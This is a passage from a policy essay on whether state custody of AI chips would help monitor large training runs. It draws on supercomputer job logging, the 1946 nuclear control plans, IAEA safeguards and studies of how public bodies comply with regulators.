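Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. IntuitionLabs reports that a server with eight Nvidia B200s costs $400,000 to $500,000, and each B200 is about 2.27 times as fast as an H100. The server therefore costs $22,000 to $27,500 per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,250 to $40,000 per H100 in an H100 server.

The number of chips has grown much faster than the price has fallen. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock grows as fast as the quarterly additions, which double every nine months, it will reach about 50 million at the end of 2026, including 36 million in the United States.

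| What the government buys | H100-equivalents | Cost of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 20,000 | $0.6–0.8 billion |
| A thousand clusters of 100 H100s | 100,000 | $3–4 billion |
| All AI chips in the US, end of 2025 | 14.4 million | $320–580 billion |
| All AI chips in the US, end of 2026 | about 36 million | $0.8–1 trillion |

The last row is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a third. It also excludes buildings and power equipment. With those included, the total would be $1.1 trillion at the Abilene campus's cost of about $30,600 per H100-equivalent, or $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion at IntuitionLabs' figure of $45 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt for a complete large campus.

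Paying less for older chips may not reduce the government's compensation bill much. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rental market so tight that demand stayed high even for older H100s, and owners would cite those rents when they argued about compensation. The government could earn back part of what it paid by charging users similar rents, but it would earn much less if it had banned the large training runs that many customers want the chips for.

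A single purchase would not be enough either. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's economic output. The Department of Energy's office for scientific computing has a budget of around $1 billion a year. If a government took the existing chips but left companies free to buy new ones, it would hold less than half the stock within a year or so. To prevent this, it would have to match their spending or make them hand over each new delivery.

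### What governments know about their own supercomputers

Oak Ridge's Frontier has 9,408 computers, or nodes, with four AMD chips each. The laboratory checks users' identities before giving them accounts, and foreign nationals need separate approval. The Department of Energy warns users at login that they have no expectation of privacy and that staff may monitor and copy anything on the system. Cloud hosts promise their customers nearly the opposite. This difference is probably the largest practical advantage of a public machine for monitoring. A private host could adopt the same terms, but its customers could leave.

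Scheduling software called Slurm controls when each job runs. For each job it records the user, the project, the number of nodes, and the start and end times. Several American centres add a tool called XALT, which logs the program that a job starts and the software libraries it uses. Together these records cover most of the third monitoring task, identifying users, and part of the fourth, establishing what the chips compute. They don't show what a program is for, and users write and name many of the programs themselves.

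Frontier shows how much monitoring under state custody depends on the people who approve projects. Each node is rated at 1,532 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash et al., 2023) reports achieving about a third of that. At this rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 545,000 node-hours, or 58 hours on the whole machine. INCITE awards on Frontier are commonly several hundred thousand node-hours. A single ordinary science project could therefore come close to the upper limit in the draft agreement of 2025, and its reviewers would have judged it on scientific merit. Custody lets officials ask whether a project is dangerous, but someone still has to make that question part of the review.

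In Europe, EuroHPC owns or part-owns several large machines, and national centres run them day to day. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. EuroHPC restricts its machines to civilian work, and users report their results when a project ends. The centre can confirm from its logs how much computing time a project used, but the evidence that the work was civilian comes mostly from what the applicants wrote.

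China's network of national supercomputing centres is good evidence that state custody shows outsiders very little. The central and local governments fund the centres, and universities and other public bodies often run them. Around 2021, Chinese centres completed two of the world's fastest machines but did not enter them in the TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers. Foreign specialists learned about the machines from talks and from scientific papers by their users. Between 2015 and 2021 the United States put seven of the national centres on its Entity List because it suspected them of weapons and military work, but no foreign inspector could go in to check.

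Public money doesn't guarantee that the government itself is well informed, either. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese officials were assessing data centres nationwide, after local governments had backed so many that much of the capacity stood idle. Beijing could presumably have ordered any of these centres to report daily, but it hadn't set up that reporting, so it had to survey them.

The Western examples are also small. Frontier has the 16-bit speed of about 14,600 H100s. El Capitan, the nuclear-weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has the speed of about 44,000. Together with JUPITER, they add up to about 8% of Abilene. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. It would be several times larger than any of these three.

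### Recognising programs from job records

A user can call a program anything, so researchers have tried to identify programs by their behaviour. DeMasi, Samak and Bailey (2013), in *Identifying HPC Codes via Performance Logs and Machine Learning*, used logs of real jobs at a US supercomputing centre. Their method identified the right program more than 93% of the time. Accuracy rose above 97% when they added an "other" category for anything unfamiliar. They suggested that a centre could use this category to flag jobs outside its accepted set.

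In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) similarly classified programs using continuous measurements of each computer's processors, memory and network. They tested their method on standard benchmark programs, cryptocurrency miners, and programs that users of a production supercomputer had run over six months, and reported nearly perfect classification.

These methods suit public scientific machines, where many users run the same well-known programs for years. They would help less in an AI data centre, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one may use the same software. The operator would recognise both as training, but would have to look at the size of the job, the data or the finished model to tell them apart. The ordinary Slurm record is enough to check size if the operator adds up all the jobs in a project.

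A private host could use the same methods on the same readings. The government's advantage is that it can require every user to run the measuring software and can keep the results for as long as it likes.

### Misuse by people with legitimate access

Insiders have misused public supercomputers, mostly to mine cryptocurrency in the known cases, because mining turns computer time directly into money. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who had used more than $150,000 worth of time on foundation-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said it was a test, but neither university had authorised one. The universities discovered the mining themselves and reported it. They noted that the researcher had connected to one of the machines through a site in Europe, possibly to hide the mining.

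In February 2018 Russian security officers arrested engineers at the nuclear-weapons centre in Sarov for trying to mine bitcoins on its supercomputer. The machine was not supposed to have an internet connection, and according to the BBC the attempt to connect it alerted the centre's security department. In the same months an IT contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, altered its systems to mine cryptocurrency, using about A$76,000 worth of computer time. A court convicted the contractor in 2020. The case shows a risk at contractor-run sites, because the people who maintain the machines can often change the settings that monitoring depends on.

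These cases show that public operators catch some insiders, though nobody knows how many they miss. A miner has to connect to the internet, which gave the Sarov engineers away. Someone training a forbidden model would not need the internet during training and could carry the finished model out on a few hard drives. The insiders in these cases were also acting against their employer's wishes. If the director of the centre had ordered the work, the job records would have shown an approved project.

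### The case for custody

Supporters of government control mostly argue that the technology is too important to leave to companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would take charge of the most advanced AI work, and he welcomed the prospect. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. Sanders says that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Their reasons also apply to state custody, though neither is proposing quite what the term means here. Aschenbrenner compares the likely relationship between the government and AI companies to the one between the Pentagon and its weapons suppliers, and Sanders wants shares in AI companies.

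The best argument for state custody as an aid to monitoring is that a government that holds the chips can add a new sensor at short notice, without an owner's permission, a warrant or a dispute over compensation. It would still have to find out what its remote customers compute.

A government that holds the chips can also act immediately. An administrator can cancel a job on a supercomputer with one command, while a regulator may first have to persuade a judge or a host. A regulator with the legal power to pause a job before a hearing would be nearly as fast, as long as its inspectors were on site or could pause the job remotely.

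Scher and colleagues leave chips in private hands in their draft, but they accept that others may prefer a stricter agreement, which might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. Guards and restricted access would make theft harder but would also hinder foreign inspectors.

### The case against

The simplest objection to state custody is its cost, which is close to decisive against a complete takeover. The government would spend a trillion dollars to learn what it could mostly learn from sensors, inspectors and reporting duties. Monitoring equipment for the same chips would cost about $100 billion even at Cankaya's upper limit of 10% of the hardware's cost. The objection doesn't apply to small clusters, where buying the chips for a few billion dollars might be cheaper than years of inspections.

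The second worry is that the government would run the machines badly. *What AI nationalization could really look like* reports that Samuel Hammond, of the centre-right think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it implausible that Washington would buy a leading AI company, partly because of the price and partly because the purchase would probably damage what the government was trying to control. The national laboratories partly answer this worry, because their contractors have run some of the world's fastest computers for decades. But the laboratories work slowly. The Department of Energy announced the contract for the Frontier supercomputer in May 2019, and the machine opened fully to users in April 2023. At the current rate, the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter would grow about fortyfold over four years.

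Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), worries that such control would harm innovation. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) from "soft" forms such as shareholdings, and rejects both because officials would choose which companies and technical solutions deserve support. A government could answer that it would hold only the hardware and rent it to anyone who kept the rules. That would preserve competition between developers, but machine time is scarce, and whoever allocates it decides who can train a large model. Auctions would leave less room for favouritism than committees, but would give most of the time to the richest companies. Supporters of the draft agreement would add that their rules are meant to slow progress in large-scale training, whoever holds the chips.

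Thierer's more serious point is about politics. The R Street Institute cites reports by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that state-owned companies suffer from "politically motivated ownership interference". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes a government that is shareholder, regulator and customer at once, and warns of AI that "becomes aligned with political power". Both organisations oppose most government intervention in the economy and are writing mainly about government shareholding. But the concern is greater for custody, because an official who runs the data centre can punish a customer by delaying its application, without the legal ground needed to punish a private data centre's customer. Outside reviewers and published criteria make this harder, as they do in INCITE, but the same government chooses the reviewers and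 can change the criteria.

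## What the history of nuclear material shows about ownership and inspection

Governments had a similar argument about uranium and plutonium in 1946. That year the United States took ownership of all the bomb material on its territory and proposed that an international body own the world's most dangerous nuclear plants. The international plan failed, and in 1964 Congress let American companies own nuclear fuel. Today international inspectors check nuclear material in most countries without owning any of it.

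A bomb or a reactor needs atoms that split in a chain reaction, usually uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, so an enrichment plant has to separate it from the rest. Plutonium forms in the uranium inside a running reactor. The same plants can supply power stations or weapons, much as a developer can use the same chips to answer users' questions or train a forbidden model.

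### Why the consultants of 1946 gave up on inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. The consultants set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

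The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for plants in national or private hands. They concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard, because making fuel and making bombs share most of their steps. An inspector at an enrichment plant would find legal equipment and material, and would have to establish what the owner intended to do with them.

This would take many inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 for a single enrichment plant. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Each question would imply that the host government might be lying, and any case of bribery or harassment could become a diplomatic quarrel. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want such a job. Without them, the inspectors would soon know less than the operators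 and would be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead. By law, it alone would own or lease the world's deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal from which reactors can also make bomb material. It alone would also run the refineries, the enrichment plants, the reactors that produce plutonium and the laboratories for atomic explosives.

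Under the monopoly, an inspector would have to prove only that a banned activity was taking place, not what it was for. Suppose a geologist finds a uranium mine. If countries are allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, the mine alone doesn't show a violation, and somebody has to follow the ore through every later step. If only the Authority is allowed to mine, a mine run by anyone else is a violation whatever its owner intends. Barnard and colleagues thought inspectors could spot a banned activity much more easily than the misuse of a lawful one.

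The Authority would still need inspectors, mainly to look for secret mines. It might ask an international court for access to a suspicious site that it had no right to enter. It would have an advantage over any outside inspector, because it could choose easily audited designs for its own plants and avoid deposits that were hard to monitor.

Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which is unsuitable for bombs until one of its ingredients is removed in a complex plant. The Authority would lease them this fuel on terms that gave its staff the right to enter the stations. Barnard and colleagues estimated that turning the fuel from one such station into a few weapons might take two or three years.

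The Acheson-Lilienthal Report admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against a host country. It proposed spreading the plants among nations, so that a government that seized those on its soil would not be far ahead of the others. The Authority's monopoly would therefore give early warning of a breakout but would not prevent one.

### What became of the plan

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to negotiate, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations on 14 June. The plan kept the monopoly on dangerous plants and the idea that anyone else's plant would be an "unambiguous danger signal". Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

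But Baruch weakened the rule on mines. He asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control depending on local conditions. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, writes that a mining engineer on Baruch's staff and several mining executives argued against international ownership because they thought an international body could not manage so many mines. Another adviser pointed out that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of mining on which their economies depended. The version that most of the UN's atomic energy commission approved in December 1946 left ownership of mines optional. Inspectors would again have had to track lawfully mined ore, the job Barnard and colleagues had wanted to abolish.

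The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and set up controls afterwards. He rejected international ownership as interference in countries' internal affairs, and the proposed inspections as incompatible with their sovereignty. The Soviet government later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but Wu reports that most of the commission thought its proposals barely covered undeclared ones. The UN suspended the talks in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. A collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

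Nobody set up the Authority, so its history doesn't show how well international ownership would have supported monitoring. The Soviet government objected to both ownership and inspection, which suggests that ownership is no easier to negotiate. Two technical forecasts behind the plan also turned out badly. Prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, and Wu noted 26 years later that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024.

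### American law from 1946 to 1964

Congress imposed public ownership of nuclear material within the United States, which diplomats could not negotiate internationally. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. It also made the Commission the only lawful owner of plants that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who already owned such material was entitled to compensation.

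The Act combined government ownership with inspection. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract, but the contracts had to provide for reports, security rules and "frequent inspection". Researchers could borrow material, but never enough for a weapon, and the Commission had to take it back from anyone who used it in ways their application had not described. Private owners could keep natural uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer it after it was mined, and the Commission could require reports on who held it and where it went.

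By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let them own reactors under licence but kept the fuel under government ownership, an arrangement Congress called "essential to the common defense and security". The Act also created an Inspection Division within the Atomic Energy Commission to check on contractors, licence holders and the Commission's own staff. This meant the Commission was still inspecting itself, and Congress did not separate the Commission's regulators from the rest of the agency until 1974.

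In August 1964 the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act ended the government's automatic title to the fuel. Power companies would have to buy it instead of leasing it. The Commission could offer no new leases after 1970, and existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the government would keep control of the material. Companies still needed a licence to own, hold, transfer, import or export it, and the Commission could still requisition it with compensation.

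| Law | Who owned the fuel | Who could own a power reactor | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The government | The government | Reports and inspections under contracts; licences for transfers of natural uranium |
| 1954 | The government, which supplied it to users | Licensed companies | The same, plus an Inspection Division that also covered licence holders |
| 1964 | Licensed companies or the government | Licensed companies | The same, plus licences for owning the fuel |

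The government kept the large enrichment plants throughout. The 1964 law let the Commission use them to enrich uranium for its licence holders from 1969. Congress therefore gave up ownership of the fuel, but the government kept the plants that could most easily turn it into bomb material.

The accounting rules did not keep up with the change of ownership. The Commission's reporting requirements applied to material that it owned and leased out. At least 17 months after the 1964 Act, Hollingsworth, the Commission's general manager, wrote that the agency was still drafting rules to extend the requirements to privately owned material.

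Government ownership did not guarantee good accounts. A privately run fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, opened in the 1950s, when the government owned all enriched uranium in the country. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, examined uranium losses at the plant after the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee wrote to it in September 1966. Its *Report on Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* covers both the losses and the company's controls.

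As private ownership of nuclear material spread, Congress also considered raising the criminal penalties for diverting it. From 1969 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered a bill with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for certain offences.

A government could buy AI chips and lease them to companies, much as the US government leased out reactor fuel after 1954. It could then write inspectors' access into the lease and avoid some of the disputes over warrants and takings. But it could put the same terms in a licence without paying for the chips, and in either case it would have to count them. The delay after 1964 is a reason to require whoever holds the chips to report them, so that a change of owner does not leave a gap in reporting.

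### Europe's split between title and use

In 1957, six western European countries signed the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), plutonium and enriched uranium are the property of the Community. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly obtained the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to inspection rules and a few other duties. A power company therefore pays for, stores and burns its fuel, but the Community holds legal title to it.

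Euratom's legal ownership of some nuclear material adds little to monitoring. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* lists preventing diversion and exercising ownership as separate tasks. Euratom also inspects natural uranium, which it does not own. Its inspectors get their right of entry from the treaty's chapter on safeguards, as these checks are usually called. The same chapter lets the European Commission penalise a company that breaks the rules, for instance by withdrawing its material or putting the company under outside management for up to four months.

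A government could likewise declare itself the owner of every AI chip in the country and leave companies free to use them. It would learn nothing more about the chips unless it also required reporting and inspection.

### How international inspectors count nuclear material

Most countries now accept the kind of inspection that Barnard and colleagues thought could not work on its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets out countries' duties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they fulfil them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* counts this among the strongest precedents for AI. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must accept checks on all peaceful nuclear material on their territory or under their control, whoever owns it.

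The checks work as follows:

1. The plant's operator gives its government the design of the plant and regular reports on its material, and the government passes them to the Agency.
2. The Agency divides the plant into zones and keeps an account for each one, as a bank does for its customers.
3. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples, and compare the results with the reports.
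4. Between visits, seals and cameras record whether anyone has opened a container or moved the fuel.

The central calculation is the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 990. It should have 410 left. If inspectors find 407, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the Agency has to decide whether this is a measurement error or a theft. It compares the missing amount with a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that is almost ready for a weapon, the Agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

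Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, whether a company or a government owns it. The Agency therefore relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits at such plants as well as on the accounts.

The Agency covers more than a thousand sites with a few hundred inspectors, about the number that the 1946 estimate assigned to a single enrichment plant. Most of these sites are much simpler than an enrichment plant, and the Agency accepts some risk of missing a diversion, so the comparison does not prove the estimate wrong. But the Agency's work does show that governments will accept large-scale inspection of both state-owned and private plants.

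Accounts cover only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the Agency was regularly checking the material Iraq had declared. In 1997 the Agency introduced an additional agreement under which countries provide more information and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of enriched uranium, which may reveal secret work long after it has ended.

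### Military and national security exclusions

The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. It does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has voluntarily opened some civilian plants to the Agency, which inspects only a few of them. The American agreement excludes activities with direct significance for national security, and the US government decides which plants to exclude on those grounds.

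Other countries can take material out of safeguards for military uses that the treaty does not ban, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. They must first make an arrangement with the Agency, and they may not use the material for weapons. Australia and Brazil have started talks on such arrangements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the Agency checks only specified plants and material there.

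Euratom's safeguards do not cover material that a country is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. Euratom owns only material subject to its safeguards, so it neither inspects nor owns the plutonium in French warheads.

All these exclusions depend on what the material is for, not on whether a company or a government owns it. In practice they favour governments, because only a government can declare its plant military. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would let a government exempt a data centre from inspection by transferring it to the defence ministry. The United States and China have the most AI chips, and neither has ever had to accept inspection of all its civilian nuclear material. Negotiators who copied the nuclear rules therefore could not expect them to cover the data centres that matter most.

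### How far the comparison with chips holds

A government can get a clear danger signal, which was the basis of the 1946 case for a monopoly, without owning anything. Even after 1964 it was illegal to hold enriched uranium in the United States without a licence. An inspector who found some in an unlicensed warehouse could identify a violation without asking what it was for. A chip register would have the same effect, because any covered cluster missing from it would be a violation, whoever owned it.

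Chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material. They are separate objects, usually with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them without measurement error. But a monopoly on chips would be much harder to justify than a monopoly on uranium. Barnard and colleagues noted that uranium had few commercial uses and that its rich deposits were in relatively few places. There are millions of AI chips, and companies and consumers use most of them for lawful purposes.

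The monopoly argument suits chip factories better because there are few advanced ones, and an undeclared one would be as clear a signal as a secret uranium mine. Even so, instead of buying the factories, a government could make it illegal to run one without a licence.

A data centre is more like the lawful plant that worried the consultants in 1946, and its chips give an inspector less evidence than nuclear fuel does. Used fuel contains plutonium and other products in proportions that depend on how the operator ran the reactor, so measurements can expose a false declaration. A chip that has just finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has been selecting advertisements. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that inspections of data centres could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

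Inspectors would also have far less time. Baruch allowed 12 months from the seizure of a plant to the production of a bomb, and the IAEA works on a timescale of months. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's upper limit for a training run in 14 hours. A monthly inventory would come too late and would find no chips missing, because training does not use them up.

The dangerous quantity is also less stable for chips than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, and the Agency has used 8 kilograms as its figure for decades. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls by about two thirds every year.

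The closest equivalent to denatured fuel is a data centre with limits on traffic between groups of chips. This would be a weaker safeguard than Barnard and colleagues hoped denaturing would be, because an operator could install faster cables in much less than two years.

Wasil and colleagues mention another possibility that resembles the plan of 1946. Governments could hand certain kinds of advanced AI development to a joint international project and ban them everywhere else. Any other large training run would then be illegal whatever its purpose, just as any other uranium mine would have been. Unlike a mine, though, a training run inside a lawful data centre can't be seen from outside, so verifiers would still have to monitor the private data centres unless the project took over their chips as well.

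## Who can check a government that runs the chips itself

When a government runs a data centre, the regulator and the people it regulates answer to the same political leaders. The government can also declare the site secret, which is a problem for foreign verifiers. Experience in other fields gives some idea of how serious each problem would be.

### How public bodies respond to regulators

American public bodies and private companies often do the same work under the same environmental rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well the two groups complied and how often regulators punished them.

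They expected public bodies to do worse, partly because it is harder for them to raise money. A company can usually raise its prices to pay for new equipment, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to fund it. Penalties also work less well against public bodies. A regulator can put a company out of business, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly close the US Navy, and when a city's water department is fined, the residents the regulator is trying to protect pay the fine. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the public electricity company that David Lilienthal ran before 1946, later lost a series of legal disputes over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, but Congress then exempted the dam.

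The data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison accounted for differences such as facility size, past violations and local incomes.

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private firms | Statistically significant? |
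|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air-pollution rules in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, a relative increase of 9% | Yes |
| Serious breach of air-pollution rules in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, a relative increase of 20% | Yes |
| Breaches of water-safety standards | 0.02 more a year, or 14% | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 0.18 more a year, or 29% | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air-pollution breach | About 1% less likely | No |
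| Fine for an air-pollution breach | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water breach | About 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public bodies still broke the rules more often than private ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Later research on water complicates the result. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, examined about 318,000 water systems of all sizes from 1988 to 2017. Public systems exceeded contamination limits more often, but they failed to test or report about 0.09 fewer times a year. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip a test when they fear an expensive result. This matters for AI chips because a regulator would depend heavily on the operator's own reports.

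The two studies disagree about reporting, possibly because Konisky and Teodoro left out utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. Large utilities are a closer match than small ones for a data centre with thousands of chips. Both studies also rely on an EPA database whose ownership records contain errors, according to *Private Water Utilities*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

*Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) compared city water systems in four states, before and after their sale to private companies, with similar systems that stayed public. The sales led to about 1.4 fewer violations, a large drop given the sample average of 1.17. Contamination by regulated substances also fell by 20%, so the private owners had not simply stopped reporting problems. But private systems tended to charge more. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than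 private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatisation can reduce accountability, and suggested giving public bodies stronger incentives and more help instead.

On this evidence, a regulator would probably have somewhat more trouble with a public data centre than with a private one. The difference could be larger for a national government's data centre. Most of the public utilities in these studies belonged to cities and other local authorities, so a state inspector could fine them without fining their own employer.

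### Self-regulation at American nuclear weapons plants

The United States has regulated private nuclear sites differently from government-run ones. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, regulated private reactors and made the material for nuclear weapons. Congress then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate private reactors, which it can order to close. The weapons plants went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 and mostly continued to check its own safety.

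Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) describes how the US government shielded weapons production from independent oversight during the Cold War, and the serious harm to workers, neighbours and the environment. The Hanford plutonium works in Washington state is still the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere. ArcaMax reports that the government, by paying benefits, has acknowledged that exposures at the weapons sites sickened or killed thousands of workers.

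Private contractors ran many of these plants, including Hanford, so a company's presence did not ensure that outsiders learned of the problems. The contractors worked under the same secrecy rules as the government and depended on it for their income.

Outside oversight came late. State regulators gained more power in the 1980s and 1990s, but in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations of pollution law at a uranium plant. Later that year, Congress changed the law on hazardous waste to let states impose such fines.

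In 1988 Congress also created the five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). GAO's *Management of DNFSB* calls it the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at about 100 defence nuclear facilities. The board can enter sites, demand reports and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. According to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, the Department of Energy had never formally rejected a recommendation.

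That cooperation has since broken down. The board has lacked the members it needs for some formal decisions since January 2025, as American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) explains. The law also obliges the board to tell Congress every six months which requests for information the department has refused, and these letters record a rapid change:

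- In July 2025, Summers (2025), then the acting chairman, reported no refusals.
- In January 2026, Lee (2026), by then the only remaining member, reported no formal refusals but several long delays. The board's staff had tried for five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory. While they waited, officials conditionally approved an exemption from the safety rules that their own experts' analysis had found unjustified.
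- In July 2026, Lee reported eight explicit refusals in six months, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). Some of them ended access that the board had enjoyed for years. The board could not complete a review of the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current.

In *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, Neugeboren (2026) adds that the department withheld schedules of highly hazardous activities and access to operational databases. An inspector at a state-run AI data centre would need the equivalent records, namely the job schedule and the usage logs. The board has also suspended many of its regular public reports.

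In August 2026 the department revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and plants, and cancelled four others. It calls this modernisation, but members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) worry that the changes weaken federal oversight of contractors and have asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

A government could weaken the regulator of private data centres too, by cutting its budget or leaving its seats empty. But a private operator cannot do this itself, and a company that refuses entry risks a warrant or the loss of its licence. The Department of Energy has so far refused access and has not had to stop any work.

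The board's letters also show the value of a duty to report refusals. Congress and the press know about the eight refusals because the law requires the board to disclose them. A law on public data centres could include the same duty and add the draft agreement's remedy for inadequate verification, which is to switch off the chips. An operator that refused access would then lose computing time.

### Secrecy and managed access

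Foreign verifiers face secrecy even when a government intends to keep its promises, because the openness that would prove compliance may also make the country less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

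A government that classifies a data centre can limit entry to people with a security clearance, which foreign inspectors will not have. It can also classify the job records and project names, and prosecute employees who discuss them. If it makes the site military, the site may also become legally exempt from inspection, as nuclear safeguards allow. The government can do all this without owning the chips, since a private company can host classified work. But if it runs the site itself, it can restrict access without negotiating with an operator or the operator's other customers.

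The usual compromise is *managed access*. As in the chemical plants, the host may cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, for example by letting them choose a few rooms at random. In return, the host has to find another way to answer the inspectors' question. If they may not open a server, the host might let them weigh it or measure its power use.

Managed access would work quite well for some monitoring tasks at a secret data centre. Inspectors could count covered servers, seal the doors and check that network links between groups of chips are too slow for a large training run. They would learn little about the computations, and would need something like the secure room in Cankaya's design to check them. A defence ministry would have to put its models and data into that room and trust that no secrets could leave it.

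Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify an agreement regulating data-centre computations, but that verification should be possible after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. Like Scher and Thiergart, they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. It therefore matters to a foreign verifier which part of a government has custody of the chips, because a science ministry could admit inspectors to a civilian computing centre much more easily than an army could admit them to a base.

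### Challenge inspections and intelligence

Challenge inspections let a verifier into an undeclared site under suspicion, but no state has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Uppsala University study *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) explains that states tend not to use such powers when a great power protects the suspected violator. An accusation can damage relations with that power even if the inspectors find nothing.

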